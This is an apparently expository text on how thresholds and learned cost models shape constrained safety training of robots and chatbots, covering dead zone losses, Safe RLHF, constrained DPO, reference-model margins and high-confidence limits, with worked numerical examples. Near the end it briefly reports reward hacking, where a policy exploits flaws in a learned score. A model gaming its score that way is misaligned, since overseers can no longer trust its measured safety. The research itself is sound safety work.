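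Li and colleagues prove that an unsafe run always gets a higher cost from the dead zone loss than from the standard one, if both start at the same cost and use the same learning rate η. One step of gradient descent changes a cost c to

c + η(1 − σ(c)) with the standard loss, and
c + η(1 − σ(c − δ)) with the dead zone loss.

Since σ(c − δ) is smaller than σ(c), the dead zone step is larger from any starting point, so the dead zone cost is higher after one step. If η is below 4, a higher cost before a step also means a higher cost after it, so the dead zone cost stays higher at every later step. They conclude from this that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail, in the sense that more runs exceed any given positive cost.

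The proof treats each run's cost separately and applies only the label loss to it, leaving out the comparisons and the weights that all runs share. Under this simplification, the dead zone raises an unsafe run's cost above what it would be without the dead zone, by an amount that grows towards δ and never exceeds it if the steps are small. Unsafe runs that start at the same cost also end at the same cost, whether they had 21 collisions or 200. The theorem therefore shows that the dead zone raises the costs of unsafe runs by up to δ, which increases the average. It doesn't show that the costs of the worst runs rise most, which would be necessary for the model to recover the true tail.

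In the opening example, a shift of 2 would raise the unsafe cost from +8 to +10 and put the chatbot over budget, while a shift of 0.5 would leave it within budget. The right δ depends on how far the fitted costs fall short of the true ones, which the labels don't show.

### Adjusting the dead zone during training

The cost model first trains on 18,000 queries about stored runs, with δ fixed at 1. While the policy trains, the program answers another 2,000 queries about new runs, and the algorithm adjusts δ to minimise

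(share of runs with a predicted cost above 0 − share labelled unsafe)².

If the model predicts too few violations, δ should rise. But the predicted share of runs with violations changes in jumps as costs cross zero and is flat between jumps. Gradient descent on δ therefore needs some approximation, which Li and colleagues don't specify.

Matching the shares of unsafe responses also can't determine the average cost. In the opening example, the predicted share is 10% whether the unsafe responses have a cost of +8 or +10, so the adjustment would change nothing. It can keep the zero point in place as the policy changes, but it doesn't determine how large the positive costs are.

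### True costs against the limits

The simulator records the true costs, so Li and colleagues could check each policy against the real limit. The first three tasks in the table limit how often a walking or running robot exceeds a set speed. In the last three, a robot navigates around obstacles. One column shows policies trained on the true costs, for comparison. All figures are averages over five training runs.

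| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Standard loss | Dead zone method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The standard loss stayed within the limit on Walker2d, and its excess on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between runs. On the navigation tasks it exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%. This pattern fits the explanation about collisions that lead to further collisions, though the table alone doesn't prove it. The dead zone method stayed within every limit on average, usually with a lower reward than the standard loss (3.20 versus 4.09 on Push, for example).

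On Goal, both policies nearly met the learned cost constraints they trained on, but those constraints corresponded to different numbers of collisions. The standard model's average learned cost ended at 0.12, close to its threshold of 0, while the true average was 26.97, or about 27 collisions. With the dead zone, the learned average was 0.50 and the true average was 18.50.

Better classification wasn't the main reason the dead zone model did better. On Button, the standard model was slightly more accurate, at 82% against 80%, yet its policy exceeded the limit by nearly 11 collisions. The learned cost can also be too high. RLSF, a rival method that learns a yes/no cost for each step, had an accuracy of 83% on Goal, but its policy had a learned average cost of 89.52 when the true average was only 8.20. Training therefore made the robot far too cautious, and it earned a reward of 5.78, compared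 with more than 23 for the other methods.

The full method also includes a term that rewards variation among the learned costs, so that the policy gets a clearer signal. Removing this term on Goal left the true cost almost unchanged at 18.4 but lowered the reward from 23.4 to 20.7. Setting δ to 0 and keeping the rest brought the true cost back up to 28.05, so it was the dead zone that made the policy safer.

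### A recovered distribution or a safety margin?

Li and colleagues attribute this success to the dead zone recovering the heavy tail of the true costs. A simpler explanation is that δ works as a safety margin, which they happened to set at a good size. To test their explanation, they measured how far the learned distribution was from the true one with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which grows with how much probability must move to turn one distribution into the other and how far it must move.

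| δ in the first stage | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Goal: distance | Push: true cost (limit 35) | Push: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 38.9 | 42.50 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 33.5 | 40.26 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 16.8 | 34.86 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 29.1 | 30.91 | 23.6 |

The distance is smallest at δ = 1 on both tasks, which supports the idea of recovery. If a larger δ only made the robot more cautious, there would be no obvious reason for the distance to fall and then rise again. But shifting one distribution toward the other would also reduce the distance, and shifting it too far would increase the distance again, even if their shapes still differed.

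The true cost falls every time δ rises, as it would with a safety margin. The reward also falls, except for a small increase on Goal at δ = 0.1. The final costs on Goal range from 28.05 to 16.49 across the four rows, but they would be similar if the later adjustment of δ could correct a poor starting value.

Results from a driving simulator also suggest that the distribution is not the full explanation. On a task with a blocked road, the distance was nearly the same with the dead zone (5.9) and the standard loss (6.0). Yet the standard loss exceeded the cost limit of 0.1, while the dead zone method had a true cost of 0.07.

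When Li and colleagues fixed δ at 1 but trained the cost model only on stored runs, the true cost was still over the limit, at 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push. Adding labels for new runs reduced the costs to 18.50 and 34.86, so some of the improvement came from correcting the model on the current policy's behaviour.

The evidence suggests that the dead zone works more by adding a safety margin than by recovering the cost distribution, though it may do some of both. A margin can be useful, but someone has to choose its size. Li and colleagues could see that δ = 1 worked because their simulator gave them the true costs, but a team that has to learn costs from people wouldn't have those. The same value also may not suit other raters, because noisier comparisons shrink the gaps between fitted costs, making a margin of 1 larger relative to those gaps. Setting stricter thresholds for the standard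 model is a more direct remedy, and it also lowered the true cost in their experiments, but it reduced reward more.

Noise in the preference labels also weakened the fit. With 10% of the labels wrong, the distance on Goal rose from 16.8 to 36.8 for the dead zone model and from 42.7 to 60.1 for the standard model. With 30% wrong, the dead zone model was slightly worse, at 82.8 compared with 79.6 for the standard model.

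Li and colleagues also tried the method on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the human answers that Dai and colleagues had collected. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the resulting model's responses more harmless than the original model's in 82.1% of cases, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Nobody knows the true costs of these responses, so the experiment can't show whether the dead zone corrected the average cost.

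### Asking how much worse

People could also supply information about sizes directly. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, observe that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't capture "how much more preferable" one option is than another. Their example is a robot on a small grid with ordinary, orange and red squares. A route through ordinary squares is good, one through orange squares is bad, and one through red squares is only slightly worse than the orange route. Comparing the routes in pairs gives the right order but doesn't show that the difference between the ordinary and orange routes is much larger than the difference between the orange and red ones.

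Their model adds a margin m to each comparison. In terms of costs, the probability that a person calls the worse run more harmful becomes

σ(cost of the worse run − cost of the better run − m).

With a margin of 2, a gap of 2 gives a probability of only 0.5, so training widens the gap to fit the person's answer. Comparisons with a larger margin therefore end up with larger gaps. Because runs differ in length, the model uses the average reward per step instead of the total.

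To reduce the number of questions, people sort runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the algorithm treats every pair from different groups as a comparison. People also compare the sizes of the gaps between groups. In the grid example, a person says the gap between the good and orange routes is about twice the gap between the orange and red routes. The researchers then tune the margins until the learned averages have that ratio.

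In one of Papadimitriou and Brown's tests, a moving point must reach a goal past two forbidden regions. The true penalties are 10 for entering one region and 100 for entering the other, so a method that learned only which region is worse would miss that it is ten times worse. They report that, across their simulations, their method learned constraints of different severity more accurately than existing methods.

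They also assume more than a cost model for a chatbot could. The algorithm is given the rest of the reward, including a loss of 1 for every step before the goal, and this gives the penalties a unit. A state outside the forbidden regions has zero penalty by definition, which sets their zero point. The method subtracts the penalties from the reward, so it needs no threshold.

For a constraint on the average, it makes sense to ask raters for a ratio. In the opening example, the chatbot is within budget as long as an unsafe response is at most nine times as far above zero as a safe one is below it. But a rater would have to distinguish eight times from ten times, and Christiano and colleagues found that people are less consistent when they score behaviour than when they compare it. Severity grades would be easier to give, but they only sort harms into broad classes. Precision matters even more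 for safer chatbots. If only 1% of responses are unsafe, the critical ratio is 99, and the rater would have to judge whether an unsafe response is 90 or 110 times as far from zero as a safe one.

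## How does moving the threshold change the trained policy?

Lowering the threshold τ by 1 can change nothing, or it can cut the share of a chatbot's answers that give full instructions for something dangerous from 15% to under 1%. The effect depends on where τ lies relative to the costs of the chatbot's possible responses. For language models, the best policy under a given τ has an exact formula, so the effect is easy to calculate in a small example.

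### The best policy for each weight on cost

Besides reward and cost, constrained training of a language model usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for straying from the reference model. With λ fixed, the objective for a prompt x is

Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − λc(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

summed over all responses y. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises it:

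π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r − λc and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z_λ(x) − β × (Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so no other policy does better.

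Dividing the probabilities of two responses removes Z_λ(x):

π_λ(y₁ | x) / π_λ(y₂ | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) · exp((reward gap − λ × cost gap) / β).

Only gaps appear here, and comparisons determine those gaps. Comparisons of helpfulness and harm, together with β and the reference model, therefore determine a family of policies, one for each λ, and the threshold only selects one of them.

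Moving the threshold τ changes the policy by changing λ, the weight on cost. The average cost falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. So unless τ is very high or very low, exactly one λ gives an average cost equal to τ. Liu and colleagues prove that the constrained problem has strong duality, so the policy for that λ is the best of all the policies that meet the constraint.

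At the optimum, loosening the safety threshold τ by a small amount improves the best achievable objective by λ times that amount.

### A wrong zero acts through the average

A prompt offset b(x), which same-prompt comparisons can't detect, doesn't change the policy formula either. Adding it to every cost multiplies both the numerator and Z_λ(x) by exp(−λb(x)/β), and the two factors cancel. But the average cost rises by the average of b(x) over the training prompts, so a threshold of τ on the shifted costs has the same effect as a threshold of τ minus the average offset on the original ones. Under an expected-cost constraint, setting the zero point of the cost scale wrongly for 10,000 prompts is therefore equivalent to a single error in the threshold.

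Suppose two equally common prompts both have the four responses from the earlier example, with the first set of costs (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5). A faulty cost model adds 2 to every cost for one prompt and subtracts 2 for the other. The average offset is 0, so λ and the policy that training aims for are the same as with the original costs.

A per-response constraint with a threshold of 0 would give the wrong result for both prompts. For the first, even the refusal now has a cost of 0.5, so no response meets the threshold. For the second, the partial instructions pass with a cost of −1.5.

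In practice, the offsets may not cancel. Costs on harmless prompts can drift downwards, which loosens the limit for the dangerous ones. If three quarters of the training prompts are about soup, with a cost of −1 for every response, and the rest are dangerous, a threshold of 0 on the overall average allows responses to the dangerous prompts an average cost of 3. That is higher than the cost of full instructions.

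### Four responses at six thresholds

Calculating the policy for each threshold also requires rewards for the four responses in the example. The refusal (A) has a reward of 0, the general safety information (B) 1, the partial instructions (C) 2 and the full instructions (D) 3. The reference model gives all four equally often, and β is 1. The rewards are invented, like the costs, and the table is calculated from the formula, not from a trained model.

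| τ, first costs | τ, second costs | λ | A | B | C | D | C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 or more | −0.36 or more | 0 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% | 88% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.36 | 9% | 17% | 32% | 42% | 74% |
| 0 | −2 | 0.89 | 25% | 28% | 32% | 15% | 46% |
| −0.5 | −2.5 | 1.25 | 40% | 31% | 24% | 5% | 29% |
| −1 | −3 | 1.88 | 63% | 26% | 11% | 0.7% | 11% |
| −1.4 | −3.4 | 3.38 | 91% | 8% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 0.8% |

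The two sets of costs fit the raters' comparisons equally well, but the second costs are all 2 lower than the first, so getting the same policy from them takes a threshold that is also 2 lower. With a threshold of 0, the first costs give a λ of about 0.89, and D makes up 15% of the answers. Under the second costs, a threshold of 0 has no effect, so λ is 0 and D makes up 64% of the answers.

A threshold of 0 isn't very safe even under the first costs, since C and D together still make up 46% of the answers. The costs of the refusals and the safety information offset those of C and D.

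Tightening the threshold can make some harmful responses more common. Partial instructions increase from the first row to the second because the weight on cost reduces the probability of D most, and some of that probability moves to C. Below a threshold of 0, each step reduces both C and D, but the last steps need much larger increases in λ. Lowering τ from −0.5 to −1 requires raising λ by 0.63, and lowering τ by another 0.4 requires raising λ by another 1.5. By then most answers are refusals, so the variance of the cost is small and the average cost responds only weakly to λ.

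The average reward also falls as the chatbot becomes safer, from 2.49 in the first row to 1.35 at a threshold of 0 and 0.10 in the last row, where the chatbot refuses 91% of the time.

### The same average cost from a different constraint

A per-response constraint with the first costs and a threshold of 0 gives a different kind of policy, which never produces C or D and divides the probability between A and B in proportion to exp(r/β). The chatbot refuses 27% of the time and gives safety information 73% of the time, and the average cost is −0.77.

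An expected-cost constraint with a threshold of −0.77 has the same average cost, but its best policy is much less attractive:

| Constraint | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response at most 0 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Average at most −0.77 | 51% | 30% | 17% | 2% | 0.71 |

The second chatbot refuses more often, gives harmful instructions in about a fifth of its answers and still gets slightly less reward. Its objective is higher only because it stays closer to the reference model, which gives all four responses equally often. So a constraint on the average can allow some harm in return for a smaller change to the model rather than for more helpfulness.

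The per-response policy stays the same for any τ from −0.5 up to, but not including, 0.5, while the expected-cost policy changes gradually throughout this range. At τ = 0.5, the per-response constraint starts to allow partial instructions, which then make up 67% of that policy's answers.

With the first set of costs and a threshold of 0, lowering the penalty strength β from 1 to 0.1 almost eliminates full instructions but raises partial instructions to 62%. The average cost is 0 in both cases, but the unsafe share rises from 46% to 62%. A threshold on the average cost therefore doesn't determine the share of unsafe responses, even when the costs are exactly right.

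### Thresholds that are too loose or too strict

If the λ = 0 policy already meets the limit, the constraint is slack and doesn't change the policy. Under the second set of costs, the λ = 0 policy has an average cost of −0.36, so thresholds of 0, 5 and 500 all produce the same chatbot. Someone who lowered the threshold from 5 to 0 and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't be made safer.

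A threshold can also be too low for any policy to meet, because a policy's average cost can't be below that of its safest responses. Under the first costs, a chatbot that always refuses has an average of −1.5, so any threshold below that is infeasible. The measured cost stays above the threshold, and the algorithm keeps raising λ. In theory this moves the policy towards constant refusal, but in practice the growing weight on cost can also destabilise training.

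Useful thresholds run from −1.5 to 1.64 for the first costs and from −3.5 to −0.36 for the second. A threshold of −3 is infeasible for the first costs and gives 11% unsafe answers for the second. If a cost model instead added 2 to each of the first costs, refusals would have a cost of 0.5 and even a threshold of 0 would be infeasible. So the same comparisons and the same threshold of 0 can produce a chatbot that usually gives full instructions or one that refuses everything, depending on the offset.

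With many prompts, the limits of the range are averages over all of them. A few prompts on which every response has a very high cost can raise the lowest achievable average enough to make a threshold infeasible, even if the chatbot could answer most prompts safely. Lowering the threshold further wouldn't help with those prompts, and it would make the chatbot more cautious on the rest.

### Constrained DPO with a limit of 0

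Liu and colleagues use the policy formula to train a language model without reinforcement learning. Their method, constrained DPO, starts with a trained reward model and cost model and an initial λ. It then repeats four steps:

1. Give each response in an existing dataset the score r − λc.
2. Generate new preferences between pairs of responses, using the Bradley-Terry model with these scores.
3. Train the policy on the new preferences with DPO.
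4. Measure the policy's average cost. Raise λ if it is above the limit and lower it if it is below.

A prompt offset cancels in the second step and affects only the fourth, where the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit. A researcher could make the limit stricter by changing one number in that step, but the new λ would require new preferences and another round of DPO.

Liu and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B and set the limit to 0. They tested each model on 2,000 prompts with five responses per prompt.

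| Model | λ | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Constrained DPO | 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |
| Constrained DPO | 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | adjusted in training | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |

The experiment varied λ rather than the threshold, but its results can stand in for a test of different thresholds. This is because a policy that is optimal for some λ is also optimal for a threshold equal to its own average cost. Any policy with a higher objective at the same or a lower cost would also have been better at that λ. If training came close to the optimum, λ = 0.4 corresponds to a threshold of about −0.6 and λ = 1 to one of about −9.5. Moving from the first threshold to the second lowers the average reward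 by 1.36.

Liu and colleagues prefer the constrained model with λ = 0.4 to the one with λ = 1, since it meets the limit of 0 with more reward. But its costs vary widely. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the costs follow a normal distribution, about 49% of its responses have a positive cost, compared with about 22% for λ = 1. If the figures are variances, as the text describes them, the share for λ = 0.4 would be 44%. These estimates are rough, because the real costs may well form separate safe and unsafe clusters. They still suggest that a chatbot can meet a limit of 0 while the cost model classifies nearly half of its answers as unsafe.

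The Safe RLHF chatbot's average cost of −11.64 in this test is harder to explain, because its training used a threshold of 0. At the exact optimum, either the average cost equals the threshold or λ is 0, and a policy trained with λ = 0 would be unlikely to have such a low cost, since ordinary DPO ended at 12.45. The test prompts may have been easier than those in training, or the cost model may have differed in strictness between training and the test. Training may also have pushed the average cost below the threshold and stopped before λ came back down.

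The base models also differed, since the Safe RLHF chatbot started from Alpaca-7B. The difference in reward, 4.26 against 0.39, may therefore not be due to the training methods alone.

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost and found that an adjustable λ did better than any of them. But by strong duality, some fixed λ gives the same optimal policy as the constraint, so in theory adjusting λ can't improve on the best fixed value. That value may lie between the ones they tried, which included 0.5, 1 and 2, or changing λ during training may help because real training never quite reaches the optimum. The result supports adjusting λ as a practical way to train, but it isn't evidence that a particular threshold is right.

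### Safe RLHF's thresholds of 0 and −3

Dai and colleagues introduced the threshold to control the probability of harmful responses. They don't explain in the main text why they lowered it from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third, or what probability a threshold of −3 should produce.

If labels follow the logistic model, about 5% of raters would call a single response with a cost of −3 unsafe. An average cost of −3 is much less informative. Suppose no response has a cost below −M. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity exceeds a given value, then implies that the share of responses with a positive cost is at most 1 + τ/M. For τ = −3, this limit is 25% if M is 4 and 75% if M is 12. For τ = 0, it is 100%, so an average of 0 guarantees nothing about the share.

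The fall in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds doesn't show what the threshold did, because several things changed along with it:

- Each round had a new cost model, so a cost of −3 in the third round may not represent the same harm as −3 in the second.
- The researchers added prompts designed to break the chatbot from the second round on. This changed the average cost that the algorithm compared with the threshold.
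- Each round also brought new preference data and a new reward model.
- The chatbot had more training by the third round, and the first round, with its threshold of 0, had already made its responses much safer.

The same threshold had different effects in the last two rounds. In the second round, harmful responses became less common. In the third, the chatbot mainly moved towards higher reward while most of its responses stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues explain that the model was already safe enough by then, so training tended to preserve its harmlessness rather than increase it. In the policy formula, the constraint was probably close to slack and λ was small.

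Human evaluators also found the final chatbot more helpful than the original model. Its Elo scores, which are calculated from wins and losses in comparisons between models, were 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. A stricter threshold alone can't explain the gain in helpfulness, because tightening a constraint never raises the best achievable objective. Most of that gain presumably came from training on the reward model.

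To measure the effect of the threshold, researchers would have to repeat one round from the same starting model, with the same prompts, reward model and cost model, and change only τ. They would also have to ask people how many responses were unsafe, because the average cost doesn't show this. In the language model experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, Safe RLHF and the dead zone method ended with nearly the same average cost, −2.97 and −3.03, although the dead zone method did noticeably better on harmlessness.

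### Stricter limits for a robot

Researchers often train robot controllers without a permanent penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the policy formula doesn't apply directly. The threshold still affects the policy through λ. On the Goal task, the standard cost model had produced a policy with a true average cost of 26.97, above the threshold of 20. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of model with thresholds of 20, 18, 15 and 10 to see whether a stricter threshold would correct the error.

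Lower thresholds reduced the true cost but, Li and colleagues report, gave a worse balance of reward and safety than the dead zone method. They argue that this is because moving the threshold only shifts the cost distribution without correcting its shape.

This is plausible because a lower limit selects a more cautious policy from the family of policies that the learned costs define. If those costs treat a serious series of collisions as only slightly worse than a brief one, a higher λ makes the robot more cautious about both but doesn't correct their relative weights. The robot then gives up reward to avoid minor risks while still taking some serious ones. Changing the cost model can produce a better family. But the experiment covers only one task, so it doesn't show that stricter limits always do worse.

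Li and colleagues also object that the method would be hard to use outside a simulator. When people label runs as safe or unsafe, the limit is implicit in their answers, so a researcher can't lower it from 20 collisions to 15 by changing a number. The researcher could ask the raters to apply a stricter standard, or keep the labels and lower the threshold on the learned cost from 0 to a value such as −1. The second option is easy, but the researcher wouldn't know how many collisions it prevents.

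Even with a numerical limit, a team needs to know the size of the error to choose the right correction. The policy's true cost was 35% above its limit of 20. If it stayed 35% above any limit, lowering the limit to about 15 would bring the true cost down to 20. But the 35% was calculated from the simulator's true costs, which a team learning costs from people wouldn't have.

A policy may also miss its limit for reasons unrelated to learned costs. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested seven methods that learn from recorded runs, training each at three cost limits. With costs rescaled so that every limit equals 1, six of the seven exceeded the limit on average on the Safety Gym robot tasks, with costs from 1.01 to 3.15. The seventh, which only imitates safe runs, averaged 0.60. The benchmark averages results across the three limits, so it doesn't show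 how each method responds to a stricter one. An average of 1 could mean that a method met all three limits exactly, or that its cost was 0.5 at two of them and 2 at the third.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive limit on expected cost is the wrong goal for robots working near people, because no collision is acceptable, and that their policies should achieve zero cost with high reliability. If costs are never negative, setting the threshold on average cost to 0 expresses this goal.

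Suppose we try to reach that threshold with a weight λ on cost. In the four-response example, let A and B have a cost of 0 and C and D a cost of 1, so that the average cost is the unsafe share. Reducing this share to 1% takes a λ of about 6.6, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 8.9. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to λ, so no finite λ reduces the share to 0.

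## How else can a threshold be chosen?

So far, every threshold on a learned cost has been a number on the cost model's scale, such as 0 or −3. Such a number means little unless the scale's zero has a meaning. Some alternatives don't need a zero, and others use new human judgements to set one. A few leave the zero unchanged and solve a different problem.

### A margin over the reference model

A team can require a model to become safer by a stated amount, without saying how safe it must be in the end. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, replace the threshold with a margin m over the reference model:

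C(π_ref) − C(π) ≥ m.

Both averages use the same prompts, so if every cost for prompt x rises by an offset b(x), both rise by the average offset and the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons within each prompt are therefore enough to check the constraint, even though they can't determine either average.

In the four-response example, the reference model gives all four responses equally often. Its average cost is 0.25 under the first set of costs and −1.75 under the second. A margin of 1.25 therefore requires the trained policy to average at most −1 under the first and −3 under the second. Both limits lead to the same policy, with a λ of 1.88 and harmful instructions in 11% of answers, whereas a fixed threshold of 0 gave two very different policies.

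Huang and colleagues point out that a margin m amounts to a threshold of C(π_ref) − m, so the two forms are mathematically equivalent. They differ in whether someone has to choose m or the threshold itself in advance. Their error bound reflects this difference by requiring the cost model to be accurate about gaps between responses to the same prompt, while allowing any error that depends only on the prompt.

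To find λ, they draw responses from the reference model and score each one for reward and cost. The policy formula gives how much more or less often the best policy for a given λ would produce each response, so they can reweight the sample to get that policy's average cost without any training. They pick the λ at which the average falls by m and then train the model once. They tried this on Alpaca-7B with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4 (a negative margin lets the model become less safe). The trained models came close to the predicted improvements on the cost model that Dai and colleagues released.

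Another version has no cost model at all. It first trains a policy π_safe with DPO on harm comparisons alone. By the DPO formula, the cost of a response is then −β log(π_safe/π_ref) plus a prompt offset. The offset cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, which leaves

C(π_ref) − C(π) = β × (average of log(π_safe/π_ref) under π − the same average under π_ref).

Every term on the right comes from the probabilities that the models assign to text. Huang and colleagues note that this kind of training wouldn't work with an absolute threshold, because the offset would remain.

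A margin is weak because it can only make a model safer than the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives full instructions 90% of the time and partial instructions the rest of the time, for an average cost of 2.3 under the first costs. A new model that gives full instructions 25% of the time and partial instructions the rest of the time has an average cost of 1.0. The reduction of 1.3 exceeds the margin of 1.25, even though the new model never gives a harmless answer.

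A margin is most useful when people have already accepted the reference model. If the reference model is a chatbot that a hospital has used for a year without complaints, a margin of 0 sensibly requires the new model to be no more harmful on average than the old one. The acceptable level then comes from the hospital's experience with the old chatbot. Margins other than 0 also depend on the unit of cost, which depends on how much the raters disagree.

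### Comparing whole distributions

An average can improve while the worst responses stay as they are. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address this with a method called RAD, which compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them position by position. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of responses doesn't exceed, the constraint is

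average over q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement. The limit is again relative to the reference model, and adding one constant to every cost changes nothing. But offsets for individual prompts need not cancel, because sorting mixes the prompts together.

Suppose the reference model's responses to two prompts each cost 1, while the new policy's cost 0 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The sorted costs are (1, 1) for the reference model and (0, 2) for the new policy. The lower half improved by 1 and the upper half got worse, which counts as no improvement, so the measure is 0.5. If we add 1 to every cost on the first prompt, all same-prompt comparisons stay the same, but the sorted costs become (1, 2) for both models and the measure drops to 0.

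The constraint also has a gap, since it counts improvements but not deterioration. In the first version of the example, the policy scored 0.5 even though its average cost hadn't changed and its worst response had become worse. Chittepu and colleagues prove that risk falls by at least κ if no position gets worse, and they say that deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges.

Weights on the positions let a developer choose which part of the distribution matters most. Equal weights limit the average cost, and putting all the weight on the top tenth limits the average of the worst 10% of costs. The cost model classified 92% of responses as safe with equal weights, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for the version focused on the worst tenth. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, that last version had a small advantage over Safe RLHF: GPT-4o-mini rated it less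 harmful in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The paper gives only the ranking loss for its cost model, so the zero used to count responses as safe may not match any human judgement of safety.

The comparison with Safe RLHF also shows how easily a relative limit becomes an absolute one. RAD used κ = 10, and Safe RLHF used a threshold of −10. Chittepu and colleagues treated these as equivalent because the reference model's average cost happened to be about 0.

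### A cut-off from held-out judgements

An absolute limit requires people to judge responses individually. The label loss uses these judgements to train the cost model. A team can also keep some labelled responses out of training and test possible cut-offs on them.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, gives an early example of such a check. Meta added a safety loss to the ranking loss of its safety reward model, so that the model also learned to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. It then applied a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a raw score of 0. With the added loss, the model correctly classified 90.4% of unsafe test responses, up from 73.0%, but its average accuracy at ranking pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. This is what one would expect if the added loss mainly moved the zero point and left the order of responses much the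 same. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can also catch more unsafe responses by rejecting more of everything, and the comparison doesn't include the share of safe responses rejected.

Both kinds of error, rejecting safe responses and accepting unsafe ones, matter in choosing a cut-off. Suppose the costs of safe responses are normally distributed with mean −2 and those of unsafe responses with mean 2, each with a standard deviation of 2.

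| Cut-off | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93% | 31% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 69% | 7% |

Held-out labels can fill in such a table, but someone has to pick the row. One way is to decide how bad each error is relative to the other. If letting an unsafe response through is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, it is better to reject any response with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe.

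The cost at which that chance reaches 10% depends on how common unsafe responses are. With the distributions above, it is −2.2 if half of all responses are unsafe and 1.5 if 2.45% are, the rate Dai and colleagues reached after three rounds. A cut-off chosen on an early model's responses can therefore be far too strict for a later model, even if the cost model is equally good on both.

A cut-off for single responses doesn't determine an expected-cost threshold either, because the same share of unsafe responses is compatible with many different average costs. To choose a threshold, a team can train policies at several values of τ, have people label a sample of each policy's responses, and keep the loosest τ whose policy is safe enough. If the aim is at most 1% unsafe responses, a sample of 299 with none unsafe is enough for 95% confidence that any one policy meets it. An aim of 0.1% takes 2,995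 responses, again with none unsafe. These sample sizes come from the binomial distribution and don't depend on the cost model.

A good cut-off can also become unreliable during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a learned score into systematic exploitation, because the policy moves to kinds of text on which the score is no longer reliable. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed limiting the reward to address this problem in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of their method for language models. Researchers first train several policies to maximise a reward model without constraints. They plot each policy's reward against its score from a "gold" model, which stands in for true quality, and find the reward beyond which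 quality stops improving. They then use the lowest of these rewards as the target in the final training and aim no higher.

This cut-off marks how far a score can be trusted. The same procedure on a cost model would find the cost below which further reductions no longer lead people to judge responses as safer, so there would be no reason to set τ lower. It would not show whether the responses at that point are acceptable.

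### A margin for sampling error

Even with a good threshold, a policy may only seem to meet it because the test sample was lucky. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this in two steps. During training, their method, HC-RLHF, requires

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where K is larger when there are fewer samples or when the developer wants more confidence. Afterwards, the algorithm runs the trained policy on prompts that it had set aside and calculates an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above τ, it returns no model and reports that it found no solution.

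For example, suppose the threshold is 0, the measured average is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 test responses, the 90% upper bound is about −0.1, so the policy passes. With 1,000, the bound is about 0.1, so the policy fails.

The margin is much wider during training because the algorithm checks many versions of the policy, which makes it more likely that one passes by chance. With a batch of 64 responses, 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the paper's formula gives a K of about 0.69, so at a standard deviation of 10 the average has to be almost 7 below the threshold.

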